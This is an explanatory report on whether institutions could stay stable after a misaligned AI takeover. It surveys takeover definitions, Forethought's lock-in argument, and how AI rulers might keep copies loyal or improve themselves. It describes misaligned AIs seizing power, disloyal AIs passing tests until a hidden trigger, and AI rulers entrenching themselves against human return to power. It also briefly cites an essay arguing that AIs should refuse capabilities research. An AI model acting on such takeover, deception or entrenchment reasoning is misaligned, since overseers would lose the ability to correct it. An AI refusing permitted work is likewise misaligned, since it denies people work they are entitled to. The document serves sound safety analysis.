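# Whether stable human institutions could survive an AI takeover, and why the question is usually set aside

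## What the question asks

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems come to hold effectively all power, so that humans can no longer overrule them. The question is what would then happen to the courts, states, banks, armies and property registers that human societies run on, and whether anyone, human or AI, could build something that lasts. The new rulers could abolish the existing institutions, ignore them, use them, or leave them running with no power over anything important. Researchers have written a good deal about how a takeover might happen and how to prevent it, but much less about the world afterwards. Most accounts end at the takeover or go on to cover only whether people would stay alive.

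### Misaligned AI and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), draw the line a little wider and include conflicts with the intentions of society at large. Misalignment differs from ordinary malfunction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the case of a system that someone builds to make money on the stock market and that loses money because it misjudges a share price. Nobody intended the loss, but the system was trying to do what its designer wanted, so it was incompetent rather than misaligned. His comparison is with two employees, one who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Misaligned behaviour is like the theft: competent, and aimed at the wrong thing. (Carlsmith concedes that he has no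 rigorous way to tell bad objectives from other faults in every case.)

An AI system can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only as long as the coin stayed in place.

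Ryan Greenblatt gives a usable definition of takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans may control them. They must seize effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth, and must not have gained it through payment or trade with humans in deals that the AIs largely keep. The definition also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power.

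The exclusions matter for institutions. A general who overthrows a government with obedient AI soldiers has staged a coup, which leads to a human dictatorship with a human office at the top. Gaining power through trade is also excluded. If AI systems bought up the world's land and factories at prices the owners accepted, and went on honouring every contract, humans might end up with very little power, but contract and property law would have held even against the strongest party. That would be about the best outcome possible for human institutions, but the definition doesn't count it as a takeover. Any conclusion that institutions fare badly after a takeover therefore leaves this case out.

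It leaves other questions open, including whether people survive (Greenblatt guesses that about half would die), whether the loss of power is permanent (as it is in Carlsmith's version of the argument), and what sort of life the survivors would have. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three losses. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a decent life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement follows almost automatically once AIs hold effectively all power, but incapacitation does not, because people might go on farming, marrying and going to court in a world whose direction they no longer affected. If human institutions have a place after a takeover,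 it is probably in a world where people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

"Loss of control", a common phrase in policy documents, is broader than "takeover". Bengio and colleagues apply it wherever AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system hiding on rented servers could meet that definition without ruling anyone. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, arguing that AI disruption alone could cause humans to lose control, even if no AI gained it.

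"The AIs" may be one system or many. Bales describes a takeover by a single system that outdoes humans across many fields, and one by a number of specialised systems that cooperate to take power. Even in principle, it is not always clear how many AIs there are, since a thousand copies of one program might act as a thousand parties or as one. The number matters because many AI rulers with different goals would have to settle disputes among themselves, while a single ruler would not. The term "AI rulers" will cover both cases.

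Takeover also differs from a gradual loss of human power in which nobody seizes control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that human influence over the main systems of society could wear away because individuals and organisations follow their local incentives and hand more and more work to machines. The AIs need not do anything deliberate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a sharper version, in which each system does what its own user wants, but competition still pushes people to rely on AI until human feedback no longer steers anything. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task at least as well as a person.) This process doesn't require misaligned AI, so it falls outside Greenblatt's definition even where the outcome is much the same.

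Misaligned systems could take over through many small seizures of power across several years, so speed does not separate the two. The gradual accounts are useful here because they deal directly with institutions, describing how states and markets could keep running while responding less to what people want. Their treatment of institutions is also thin. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), many of their omissions come from saying too little about the domains they add to a debate otherwise about technology.

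### Institutions, in form and in function

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, Seumas Miller follows sociologists in applying the word "institution" to governments, universities, hospitals, business corporations and legal systems, but also to the family and human languages. This report uses the word more narrowly, for a lasting set of rules and roles together with the bodies that apply them. That excludes the English language, which might well outlive a takeover if its speakers did, but has no rulings that AI rulers could obey or disobey. An institution is human if humans make its decisions or if it binds others on their behalf, so a court with AI judges counts, provided it enforces the claims of human beings.

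Miller distinguishes between what makes up a supreme court, which includes its judges, and what the court needs to stay in existence, which includes the public's acceptance of its authority. Judges can therefore go on sitting after the public stops accepting the court's authority, as long as something else keeps the court in existence. After an AI takeover, this might be the permission of the AI rulers.

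An institution can survive in form, meaning that its offices and procedures continue, or in function, meaning that its decisions still bind the strongest party. Imagine a parliament some years after an AI takeover. Elections take place on schedule, members debate and vote, and the resulting statutes tell citizens how to register a car or divide an inheritance. But when the AI rulers want a river valley for a power plant, they can build it even if the parliament votes against it. The parliament has survived only in form, because it cannot refuse the rulers anything.

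The difference would not always be visible. AI rulers with no interest in the valley might leave the parliament alone for decades, and its members could easily mistake this for respect. Bales notes, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, that one party can dominate another just by having power over it, even if it never uses that power. Likewise, whether the parliament binds the AI rulers depends on what would happen if they wanted something it had forbidden, and decades without interference are weak evidence about that.

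The test is strict, and some things that fail it still have value. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. They say control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. By that measure, the parliament may have real control over inheritance and none over the valley. People would have good reason to care about the inheritance rules, but they would keep those rules only as long as they were allowed to.

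### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Could stable institutions exist after an AI takeover?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether today's human institutions would continue, in form or in function. The second is whether institutions run by AI could faithfully serve values that humans had chosen. The third is whether the AI rulers could build stable institutions for whatever purposes they had.

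The best-known work in this area is about AI-run institutions that serve chosen values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Its examples of such values include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular religion. The argument depends on alignment, since an institution staffed by AIs with other goals would pursue those goals instead. The paper says almost nothing about the world after a takeover, where alignment has failed, and states openly that it leaves this out.

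A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. AI rulers might build an order that lasted a million years but preserved no human institutions. Its durability would then hurt human institutions, because whatever protected the order from rivals would also keep humans from returning to power. Human courts might also survive for a while under AI rulers who never built anything durable themselves.

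Bales mentions that if some AI systems cared about human flourishing and others did not, those that cared might set up safeguards that limited what any AI could do to people. AIs would build and run these safeguards, so they belong with the question about the rulers' own institutions. But if the safeguards enforced claims on humans' behalf, they would also count as a human institution under the definition above. Survival in function might look more like this than like a parliament that still gave orders.

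### What counts as stable

In everyday speech a stable government is one that people expect to be there in ten or thirty years. A simple model shows how far that is from what Forethought means by the word. Let the failure rate h be the chance per year that an institution ends, and suppose for the moment that it never changes. Over a short stretch of time d the institution survives with probability 1 − hd. String together enough such stretches to fill t years, make them ever shorter, and the probability of lasting the whole time becomes

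exp(−ht).

An institution with a failure rate of 1% a year has a chance of exp(−1), or about 37%, of lasting a century. It has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, which many people would call fairly stable. Its chance of lasting a million years is exp(−10,000), which is effectively zero. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it would need a failure rate of about one in ten million a year, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 1%.

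Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution very stable when it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time, meaning millions of years or more. The probability is the one an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, while still treating things like the weather as random. This separates the institution's own fragility from our ignorance of it. Someone who thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% a year or one in ten million a year should give the institution about a 45% chance of lasting a million years, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is correct. Such a case depends on whether a very low rate is possible at all, and evidence that institutions usually fail within a few centuries does not settle that.

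Assuming a constant rate is convenient but can mislead. Forethought points out that an institution could begin with enough stability for a few decades and use that time to secure a few hundred years, so the early period matters a great deal. If the rate falls, the total risk accumulated over time replaces ht in the formula, and that total can stay finite. For example, a rate that starts at 1% a year and halves every century leaves about a 24% chance of never failing.

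Lock-in is a related idea, but it does not require an institution. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if there was real uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. Human extinction is a lock-in event and leaves no institution behind. A takeover could also be one, because it might rule out every future in which humans govern while leaving uncertain which AIs would rule, or how.

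The report begins with whether the question can reasonably be left out, because the most thorough work on lasting institutions leaves it out. It then covers the conditions that make any institution last, whoever runs it, and a human-run world without lasting institutions, an outcome Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an alignment failure would probably not produce. The fate of human institutions depends on whether people survive and whether AI rulers would have any reason to keep those institutions, particularly property law. Published takeover scenarios can be used to check the answers.

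## Deciding whether the question can be left out

The clearest decision to leave the question out is in section 5.2 of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, and it makes sense given the paper's aim. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lasting institutions are feasible, and discusses only briefly whether anyone would want to build them. It argues that people with AGI could preserve detailed values, build AI-run institutions that pursued those values faithfully, and protect the institutions from disruption. The last claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers back the institution and equip it to defend itself.

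Alignment matters for the second part, about faithful AI. The authors call this part somewhat less certain than their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption, which they consider solid. In section 5.2, they defend it by arguing that the founders of a lasting institution could make do with a fairly easy version of alignment. Their AIs would not have to be much smarter than people. They also would not have to keep up with unaligned competitors, because an institution that already dominated the world could ban those competitors and use slow, wasteful methods to check what its own AIs were thinking. The AIs' values could even be slightly off. AIs assigned to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction might misjudge some edge cases and still do the job, as long as they stopped every flagrant use.

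Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could probably solve this version of the problem given enough time, but may not have it. If companies deploy AGI widely before anyone has solved alignment, a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe soon afterwards. They write that they "won't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible in such a world". They add only that failure would probably not lead to "a business-as-usual human-centric world without stable institutions", and that misaligned AIs would more likely end up ruling. A footnote allows an exception if humans coordinate not to build or deploy highly capable AI.

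The passage and its footnote imply three outcomes:

- People solve alignment, and stable institutions become feasible. Nobody has to build one, and one with badly chosen values could be a disaster in itself.
- Misaligned AIs take over.
- Humans stay in charge but have no AI they can trust to run a lasting institution, so states and laws go on rising and falling much as they always have.

### From failed alignment to takeover

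Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that failing to solve alignment would not necessarily let history go on as before. If people still kept building more numerous and capable AI systems, those systems could eventually disempower humanity for good. A sceptic may accept that aligned AGI could run a lasting institution but doubt that anyone will learn to align it, and that doubt is a reason to expect a world full of capable misaligned AIs.

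That is a good reply, but it rests on two disputable assumptions, that misaligned AIs would seek power on a large scale and that they would get it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss Nate Sharadin's objection that extreme power does not generally serve an agent's goals better than moderate power, and that disempowering humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. They answer that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that extreme power does help with open-ended goals. An AI that wants to maximise pleasure, with no limit in space or time, could use every planet it could reach, while someone who only wants to have fun tonight could not use even a second one. They add that AIs with a collection of competing habits picked up in training, and no single overriding goal, might still seek power, because any system worth calling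 AGI would probably be able to plan and so would notice that power is useful. They claim only that the argument for takeover is credible on present research, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

Carlsmith does not think AIs that tried to take over would be certain to succeed. He imagines AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and humans containing each failure, then recalling products, passing laws and signing international agreements. People have held back from tempting technologies before, as when they cut back on nuclear power after accidents or declined to clone human beings. But he thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. The argument that failed alignment would lead to takeover is therefore strongest where AI already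 does most of the important work, and weaker where people still have time to respond to smaller failures.

Carlsmith also describes a case that fits none of the three outcomes. Humans might be unable to dislodge a misaligned system, or unwilling to accept the damage of doing so, and end up sharing power with it. For example, an AI might have so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet. He doesn't analyse such arrangements in depth, but he doubts they would last, because a system with long-term goals would keep looking for more power and would keep getting chances to gain it while it remained. On that view, shared power is mostly a stage on the way to takeover, though a lasting arrangement could be one of the few settings in which a human court might still bind a misaligned AI.

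The footnote's exception has its own difficulty. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a moratorium on frontier AI would require monitoring that states might not accept. They add that in the long run, better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, on widely accessible hardware. A ban would then have to hold for as long as humans wanted to stay in charge. A ban that lasted that long would itself be a stable institution, so in a world without stable institutions, any ban would eventually fail and somebody would build superintelligence.

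Even where failed alignment leads to takeover, we learn only who would rule, not for how long. Elsewhere in their paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that nobody on Earth could overthrow. It has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of agents that reliably share its goals, and tries to stay in power. Takeover by a single system would give it that dominance but would not by itself give it reliable agents, because an AI that escaped its makers' control may be no better than they were at making its successors share its goals. The passage in section 5.2 is compatible with AI rule lasting a million years or collapsing within ten.

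### Other reasons for stopping at the takeover

An author might leave takeover out because others already cover it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), count AI takeover among the grand challenges that advanced AI would bring, but don't discuss it in depth because plenty of other writing does. That is a fair reason to leave out the risk of a takeover, but less fair for the aftermath, which the writing on takeover risk mostly leaves out too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman refer readers to Carlsmith, among others, for the danger of catastrophe, and his argument ends with the claim that humans permanently losing power would be a catastrophe.

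Carlsmith's argument has six premises. The last is that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. He lists this as a separate premise rather than making it true by definition, accepts that people can question it, and says he is not assuming that humans should always keep power. But once a reader grants the premise, the argument is complete, and the outcome counts as a catastrophe whatever happens to the courts.

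Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that researchers tend to see takeover as an ethical catastrophe, and find this especially plausible if humanity loses control over its future, people can no longer lead flourishing lives, or everyone dies. These are very different situations. Bales (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2025) asks what would have to be true for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment, and on his account people could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. A few philosophers are more hopeful, suggesting that a superintelligence might adopt the values we would hold if we were impartial and ideally rational. Rendall and colleagues, who mention this suggestion, reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings converge on moral truths, and that a system might recognise such truths without acting on them.

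Someone who only wants the probability of a catastrophe can reasonably leave the question out. Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%. Learning whether parliaments could survive under AI rule would change his estimate only if it made him doubt the sixth premise. But the question can't be left out when someone has to weigh one catastrophe against another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques involve this trade-off, because an AI that obeys its operators is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to an operator who wants to seize power. Suppose a technique cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raised the chance of a human tyranny from 5% to 8%. If the two are equally bad, the technique does harm, because the total risk rises from 15% to 16%. If a takeover is twice as bad as a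 tyranny, the technique helps a little, because the weighted total falls from 25 to 24. Choosing the weights requires some idea of what life would be like under each kind of ruler, including whether any rules would still restrain that ruler.

Other authors leave the question out because they expect a takeover to kill everyone, which would leave no human institutions to discuss. ARCHES, a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, defines misaligned "prepotent" AI as AI that humanity could neither stop nor survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict extinction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The ARCHES definition is not evidence that a takeover would kill everyone, because an AI that seized all power and let people live would fall outside it. The prediction has critics even among people who take takeover seriously. Ryan Greenblatt,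 in his notes for Redwood Research, finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. On his numbers, this reason for leaving the question out applies to about one takeover in four. Even in those cases it applies only to human institutions, because AI rulers could still build lasting institutions of their own.

Greenblatt himself doubts that his estimates should change what people do. Whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, he writes, probably shouldn't alter their actions much, because humans would lose power either way and the future would probably be much less good. He is writing about deaths, but one could make the same case about institutions. Some arithmetic shows how far it goes. Let G be the value of a future in which humans keep control, T the value of the future after a takeover, and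 p the chance of a takeover. Reducing p by one percentage point is worth

0.01 × (G − T).

If T is zero, that comes to 0.01G. If surviving institutions raised T to a tenth of G, it would come to 0.009G, so preventing a takeover would matter almost as much as before. But if work done in advance could raise T by a tenth of G, that work would be worth p × 0.1G. When p is 10%, this is also 0.01G, as much as lowering the chance of a takeover by a percentage point. Greenblatt's argument therefore works only for people who can affect whether a takeover happens but not what follows. He notes one exception himself, since measures that fail to stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce the deaths along the way.

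A tenth of G may be far too high. If most of the future's value lies in distant galaxies that the AI rulers would keep for themselves, working courts for a few billion survivors would barely change T. Anyone who thinks those courts matter much is probably giving extra weight to people alive now, or to human life on Earth.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can say anything useful about rulers so much cleverer than we are. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone interested in institutions, because gorillas could not have foreseen either rifles or national parks, and both have greatly affected them.

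Still, not every takeover requires a mind that far beyond ours. Carlsmith distinguishes better-than-human systems from arbitrarily capable ones, and warns against assuming that an AI would have every physically possible ability. If AIs closer to the human level came to rule, they would have to deal with scarce resources, long distances and perhaps one another, problems that historians and economists know something about. The rulers' main incentives might be predictable even if the details of their world were not.

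Unpredictability also doesn't favour any particular answer. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues read him as discounting the threat on these grounds, and object that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Before modern medicine people could hardly have imagined viruses, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Similarly, we can't infer whether institutions would survive a takeover from the fact that its aftermath is hard to picture. Carlsmith adds that people's actions often express bets about the future even when they make no forecasts. A company that promises to pay its AI systems in ten years is betting that something will still exist to make the payment.

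Finally, an author's model may not cover the most capable AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two parties who would both suffer heavy losses in a conflict, and argue that giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would encourage peaceful trade. The AIs they consider are at least somewhat misaligned, able to think strategically, and at least moderately capable of getting things done. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses would not fit the model, because peace in it depends on war harming both sides. They also think a contract not to disempower humanity would be unenforceable, since humans could no longer sue once AIs had broken it.

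That is a good reason for Salib and Goldstein to concentrate on the time before a takeover, when courts can still enforce some promises, but it gives us little evidence about what would happen afterward. A promise that no court can enforce is weak, but AI rulers might keep one because they cared about keeping it, or because other AIs would stop trusting them if they broke it.

### What depends on the answer

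The people with the most at stake are those already alive. Greenblatt's guess that about half of them would die implies, on average, around four billion survivors. Many of them might never notice their loss of influence over distant galaxies, but they would notice whether anyone ran a hospital, recognised their marriages or stopped their neighbours from taking their food. Any of this could fail even if the AIs had no wish to hurt anyone, for instance because they had dissolved the old government and saw no reason to replace it.

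Agreements with AI systems also depend on what the parties expect to happen later. Salib and Goldstein give the example of humans who offer AIs some computing power in exchange for the cure to a deadly disease. If the exchange happens at once, these expectations matter little. But if humans promise to pay over thirty years, an AI that expects some other system to seize power in five will discount most of the payments, unless it thinks the new rulers would honour human debts. People face the same problem in reverse if they help an AI now in return for good treatment once it is powerful. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties with conflicting values could bind themselves by jointly designing an AI that shares their compromise and has the power to enforce it. But this requires giving an AI the intended goals, which nobody knows how to do in a world heading for takeover.

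It may also be possible to make a failed outcome less bad. Carlsmith notes that developers might remove an AI's most harmful tendencies, such as a readiness to hurt humans directly, while leaving it misaligned in other ways. If partial success of this kind is possible, it matters which part succeeds. An AI that took over but kept its promises would leave a different world from one that avoided killing people but otherwise ignored them. Finnveden, the lead author of *AGI and Lock-in*, later wrote about backup plans in case alignment fails, so he apparently did not consider the subject closed. Such work competes with prevention for the same researchers, and nobody has yet been able to test whether any of it would help.

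### A test for authors

Before leaving the question out, an author can check which conclusions depend on the answer. The main claims of *AGI and Lock-in* don't depend on it, because they are about what people with aligned AGI could build. They could be true whatever happens in worlds where alignment fails.

Someone who wanted to go further and estimate how likely it is that one set of values will govern the world for the next million years would also have to consider AI takeover. Suppose she puts the chance of takeover at 30%. Takeover then adds 30 percentage points to her estimate if AI rulers would certainly build an order that lasted, and nothing if they certainly could not. An estimate that covers only human-run futures gives the same total as assuming they could not, so she would need to defend that assumption or say that her figure excludes takeover.

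## What makes an institution last, and whether AI rulers could build one

Invasions, revolts, disputed successions and gradual changes in what people value have brought down states. Forethought describes a method for avoiding these that depends on handing an institution's work to AI systems, because software doesn't age and its owners can copy it, inspect it and restore it from a backup. If the method works, it could keep a democracy or a tyranny going for millions of years, and misaligned AIs that had taken power could try to use it too.

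### Keeping a purpose intact

To serve the same purpose for a million years, an institution needs a record of that purpose that it can apply to cases its founders never imagined. Written texts do this badly. We can't ask the Bible's writers, for example, about technologies that didn't exist in their time. Forethought suggests storing the purpose in a mind that others can consult, such as an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that held a large archive about the founders and had discussed borderline cases with them at length. When a hard case came up, the institution would start the stored mind afresh, give it the facts and ask for a ruling.

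A stored mind is data, and data picks up errors. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong on some point, and the copies err independently. A majority of three is wrong when at least two copies are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. A majority of five is wrong about 0.001% of the time. Each further pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of roughly thirty.

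To see whether that is enough, imagine an institution that makes one decision a year, and a wrong choice would destroy it. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its failure rate must be about one in ten million a year. Five copies fall well short of that, seven come close, and nine are more than enough.

| Copies voting | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of a million years without a wrong decision |
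|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | effectively zero |
| 3 | 0.03% | effectively zero |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99% |

If the institution made a thousand such decisions every year, thirteen copies would still give it a 98% chance. According to Forethought, a computation of w steps takes on the order of w log(w) steps with this kind of correction, so the extra work per step grows slowly. For stored data, more efficient codes can make the error rate as low as desired using a fixed multiple of the storage space.

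All of this assumes that errors are independent. That is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents, since a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. If the data, the AIs and the means of rebuilding were kept in many distant places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Forethought uses an estimate of about one in 10,000 per century for the natural risk to humanity. An institution with that failure rate would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so it would have to be hardier than humanity is now. It probably could be, because the main global danger from natural disasters is dust that blocks out the sun for a few years, and AIs with other sources of energy could wait for it to clear.

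### Keeping the AIs loyal to it

An AI's goals can change even if it is stored perfectly. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but such a program can still learn, and an AI can't act competently without learning. Learning might not affect its values if they were a separate component, but human values seem to be mixed up with heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and Forethought accepts that the same may be true of AIs. An AI's goals also depend on its concepts. An AI tasked with protecting democracy might behave quite differently after revising its idea of what a vote is.

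The proposed institution therefore has to keep its original values even if individual AIs sometimes drift from them. It frequently resets systems that do routine work to a tested state, so they have little time to drift. When a job requires long experience, as scientific research does, copies of the AI researcher that have spent much less time on the subject check each result before anyone uses it. For an important decision, the institution starts many copies of the original AI and gives them the evidence and arguments in different orders. If their rulings depend on the order, something other than the original values is deciding the matter. Another sign of drift is when a less informed copy hears a fair summary of what a more informed copy wants and feels sure that doing it would break a rule both were supposed to follow.

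Someone also has to decide what the values mean in new situations. Forethought leans towards having a central interpreter, at least for complicated goals, with the other AIs trying to do what it would want. If AIs in different regions each kept their own interpretation, these might slowly diverge and lead to conflict. But a central interpreter is a single point of failure, so there might have to be several that settled their disagreements before anyone acted.

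Supervisors could test an AI by simulating a crisis and watching what it did, but a disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw a signal that its testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. Forethought suggests that supervisors could watch AIs more closely whenever something unprecedented happened, and could look for disloyal goals directly in an AI's internal workings. It thinks an institution willing to pay for the research would more likely than not eventually make its AIs that transparent. A very cautious institution could also halt philosophy, or even technological progress, so that its AIs never encountered an idea that might change them.

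Majority voting is much less useful here than it is against hardware faults. Copies of one AI share its weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one of them may mislead them all. If the institution had one chance in a million each year of encountering an argument that misled every copy, it would have at most a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many copies it ran. Changing the order in which copies see the evidence helps only if the order affects their conclusions.

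The remaining danger is outsiders. Forethought assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power. It argues that the institution could then build loyal AIs in far greater numbers than anyone else could build AIs of any kind, and would have the resources to watch everyone who might threaten it. It would have to stop outsiders from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or settling in parts of space beyond its reach, but might otherwise be able to leave them alone.

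The authors are less certain about preventing drift than about storage or outside threats. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but don't claim to have ruled out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. They put the chance that stability is feasible for trillions of years at 20% or more, and think aliens are most likely to disrupt it.

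### What misaligned rulers would start with

Misaligned AIs would have much of what makes an institution last from the day they took over. They would already be software, so they could preserve their values by saving a file, and error correction and distant backups work the same way whatever the file contains. A single AI ruler would also have the necessary dominance by definition, and its values would already be in a machine. A human founder who wants an institution to serve her values would first have to put them into one, which the ruler's makers had failed to do.

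Exact copying is more useful to an AI ruler than to humans, because a copy of an AI has the same goals as the original even if neither understands what those goals are. An AI ruler willing to stay at its current level of capability could staff its government with copies of itself, reset them often, and have a fresh copy judge any that had changed. Testing would also be easier, because the AI being tested would not normally be more capable than its testers. The AIs in such a regime could stay fairly well aligned with one another even if they were badly misaligned with humans.

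Copying works less well if the ruler's goals refer to the ruler itself. Forethought notes that copies of an emulated human could end up in conflict, since each would want its own happiness. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects the same problem with most AIs. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so an AI that learns to make paper clips may come to want only the paper clips it makes. It would then compete for steel with its copy, which would have the same kind of goal. Large groups of agents also often behave in ways their members didn't want, as corporations and governments do.

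### The trouble with successors

An AI ruler that wanted to become more capable would have a harder problem, because it would need to align the improved AI. Salib argues that this is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for humans, even when the improved AI is a modified version of the one aligning it.

The ruler might train its successor on its own objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. If the formula rewards each system for its own output, the successor becomes a stronger competitor. To avoid this, the two could share one running instance of the formula, so that whatever raised one system's score raised the other's. But AIs don't necessarily come to want what the formula rewards. Salib describes an experiment that rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI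 earn more reward. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards. It trains a successor with the same reward formula. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster, outscores the original, and comes to value casting. But the original AI cares about bending, not paper clips, so it has produced a more powerful AI that wants the metal for something else. To prevent this, it would have to locate its attachment to bending among billions of parameters and transfer it intact, which takes the same understanding of AI minds that its human makers lacked.

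A ruler in this position can preserve its goals by staying as it is, but becoming more capable would put them at risk. Salib thinks most AIs able to improve themselves would recognise this danger and choose not to. His argument depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with their own goals. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised any risk would begin at once and stop only when it noticed the danger, while one that could already align its successors would have no reason to stop.

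Salib expects AIs to recognize the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and then learn to solve alignment, because that is probably the order of difficulty. Nobody can solve alignment without first understanding what might go wrong, and self-improvement takes cutting-edge research as well as some awareness of one's own situation. AIs at roughly the human level would then be able to improve themselves but would prefer to wait. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time, at least if AIs got their way.

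That condition makes the argument more persuasive for the world after a takeover than for the world before one. Companies can keep improving their AIs even if the AIs would prefer to wait, but after a takeover no human could force the AI rulers to change themselves.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. It also suggests that an AI produced by training could get around Salib's problem by working out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. If that is possible, the ruler would need to understand its own tangled mind only once, well enough to write down what it wants.

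An AI ruler could also gain power without redesigning its mind, by adding processors, building narrow tools, or running copies that it deleted after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is comparatively safe, though he thinks a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. He adds that upgrading hardware might involve something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, which humans could notice and stop. After a takeover, humans would no longer be able to stop it.

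A bolder ruler might improve its AIs in small steps. Forethought describes a method in which each new system is only slightly more capable than its testers, and many fast testers with more computing time check each of its decisions. Together, the testers are meant to outthink the new system, but this may fail if it has an idea that none of them can follow. A ruler could still try the method on a system with no access to weapons and delete that system if the results looked bad.

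Some AIs might not mind being replaced. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that until alignment is robust, helping to build stronger AI is a mistake for AIs too, but allows that an AI might do it anyway if it saw its successors as a good proxy for its own values. An AI that expected a rival to delete it might also gamble on a stronger successor with roughly similar goals, since it would have little to lose. AIs that care little about preserving their values have less reason to delay self-improvement, so if self-improvement helps in taking power, the AIs that succeed may be unusually unconcerned about what their successors value.

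The successor problem seems to be a reason to expect caution or some early turmoil, but only a weak reason to think AI rule couldn't last. People may run out of time to solve alignment, but an AI that ruled alone would have as much time as it wanted, and could study its own mind for a thousand years before changing anything. If people fail to align AI because they are rushed, that is weak evidence that an AI ruler would fail too.

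### One ruler or many rivals

Rival AI rulers would not have that much time to work on alignment. If one paused to do so while another pressed ahead, the one that paused might lose everything. Such arms races may be why humans keep improving AI despite the risks. Salib argues that AIs could resist this pressure together, because findings in algorithmic game theory suggest that they would overcome such problems more easily than humans do.

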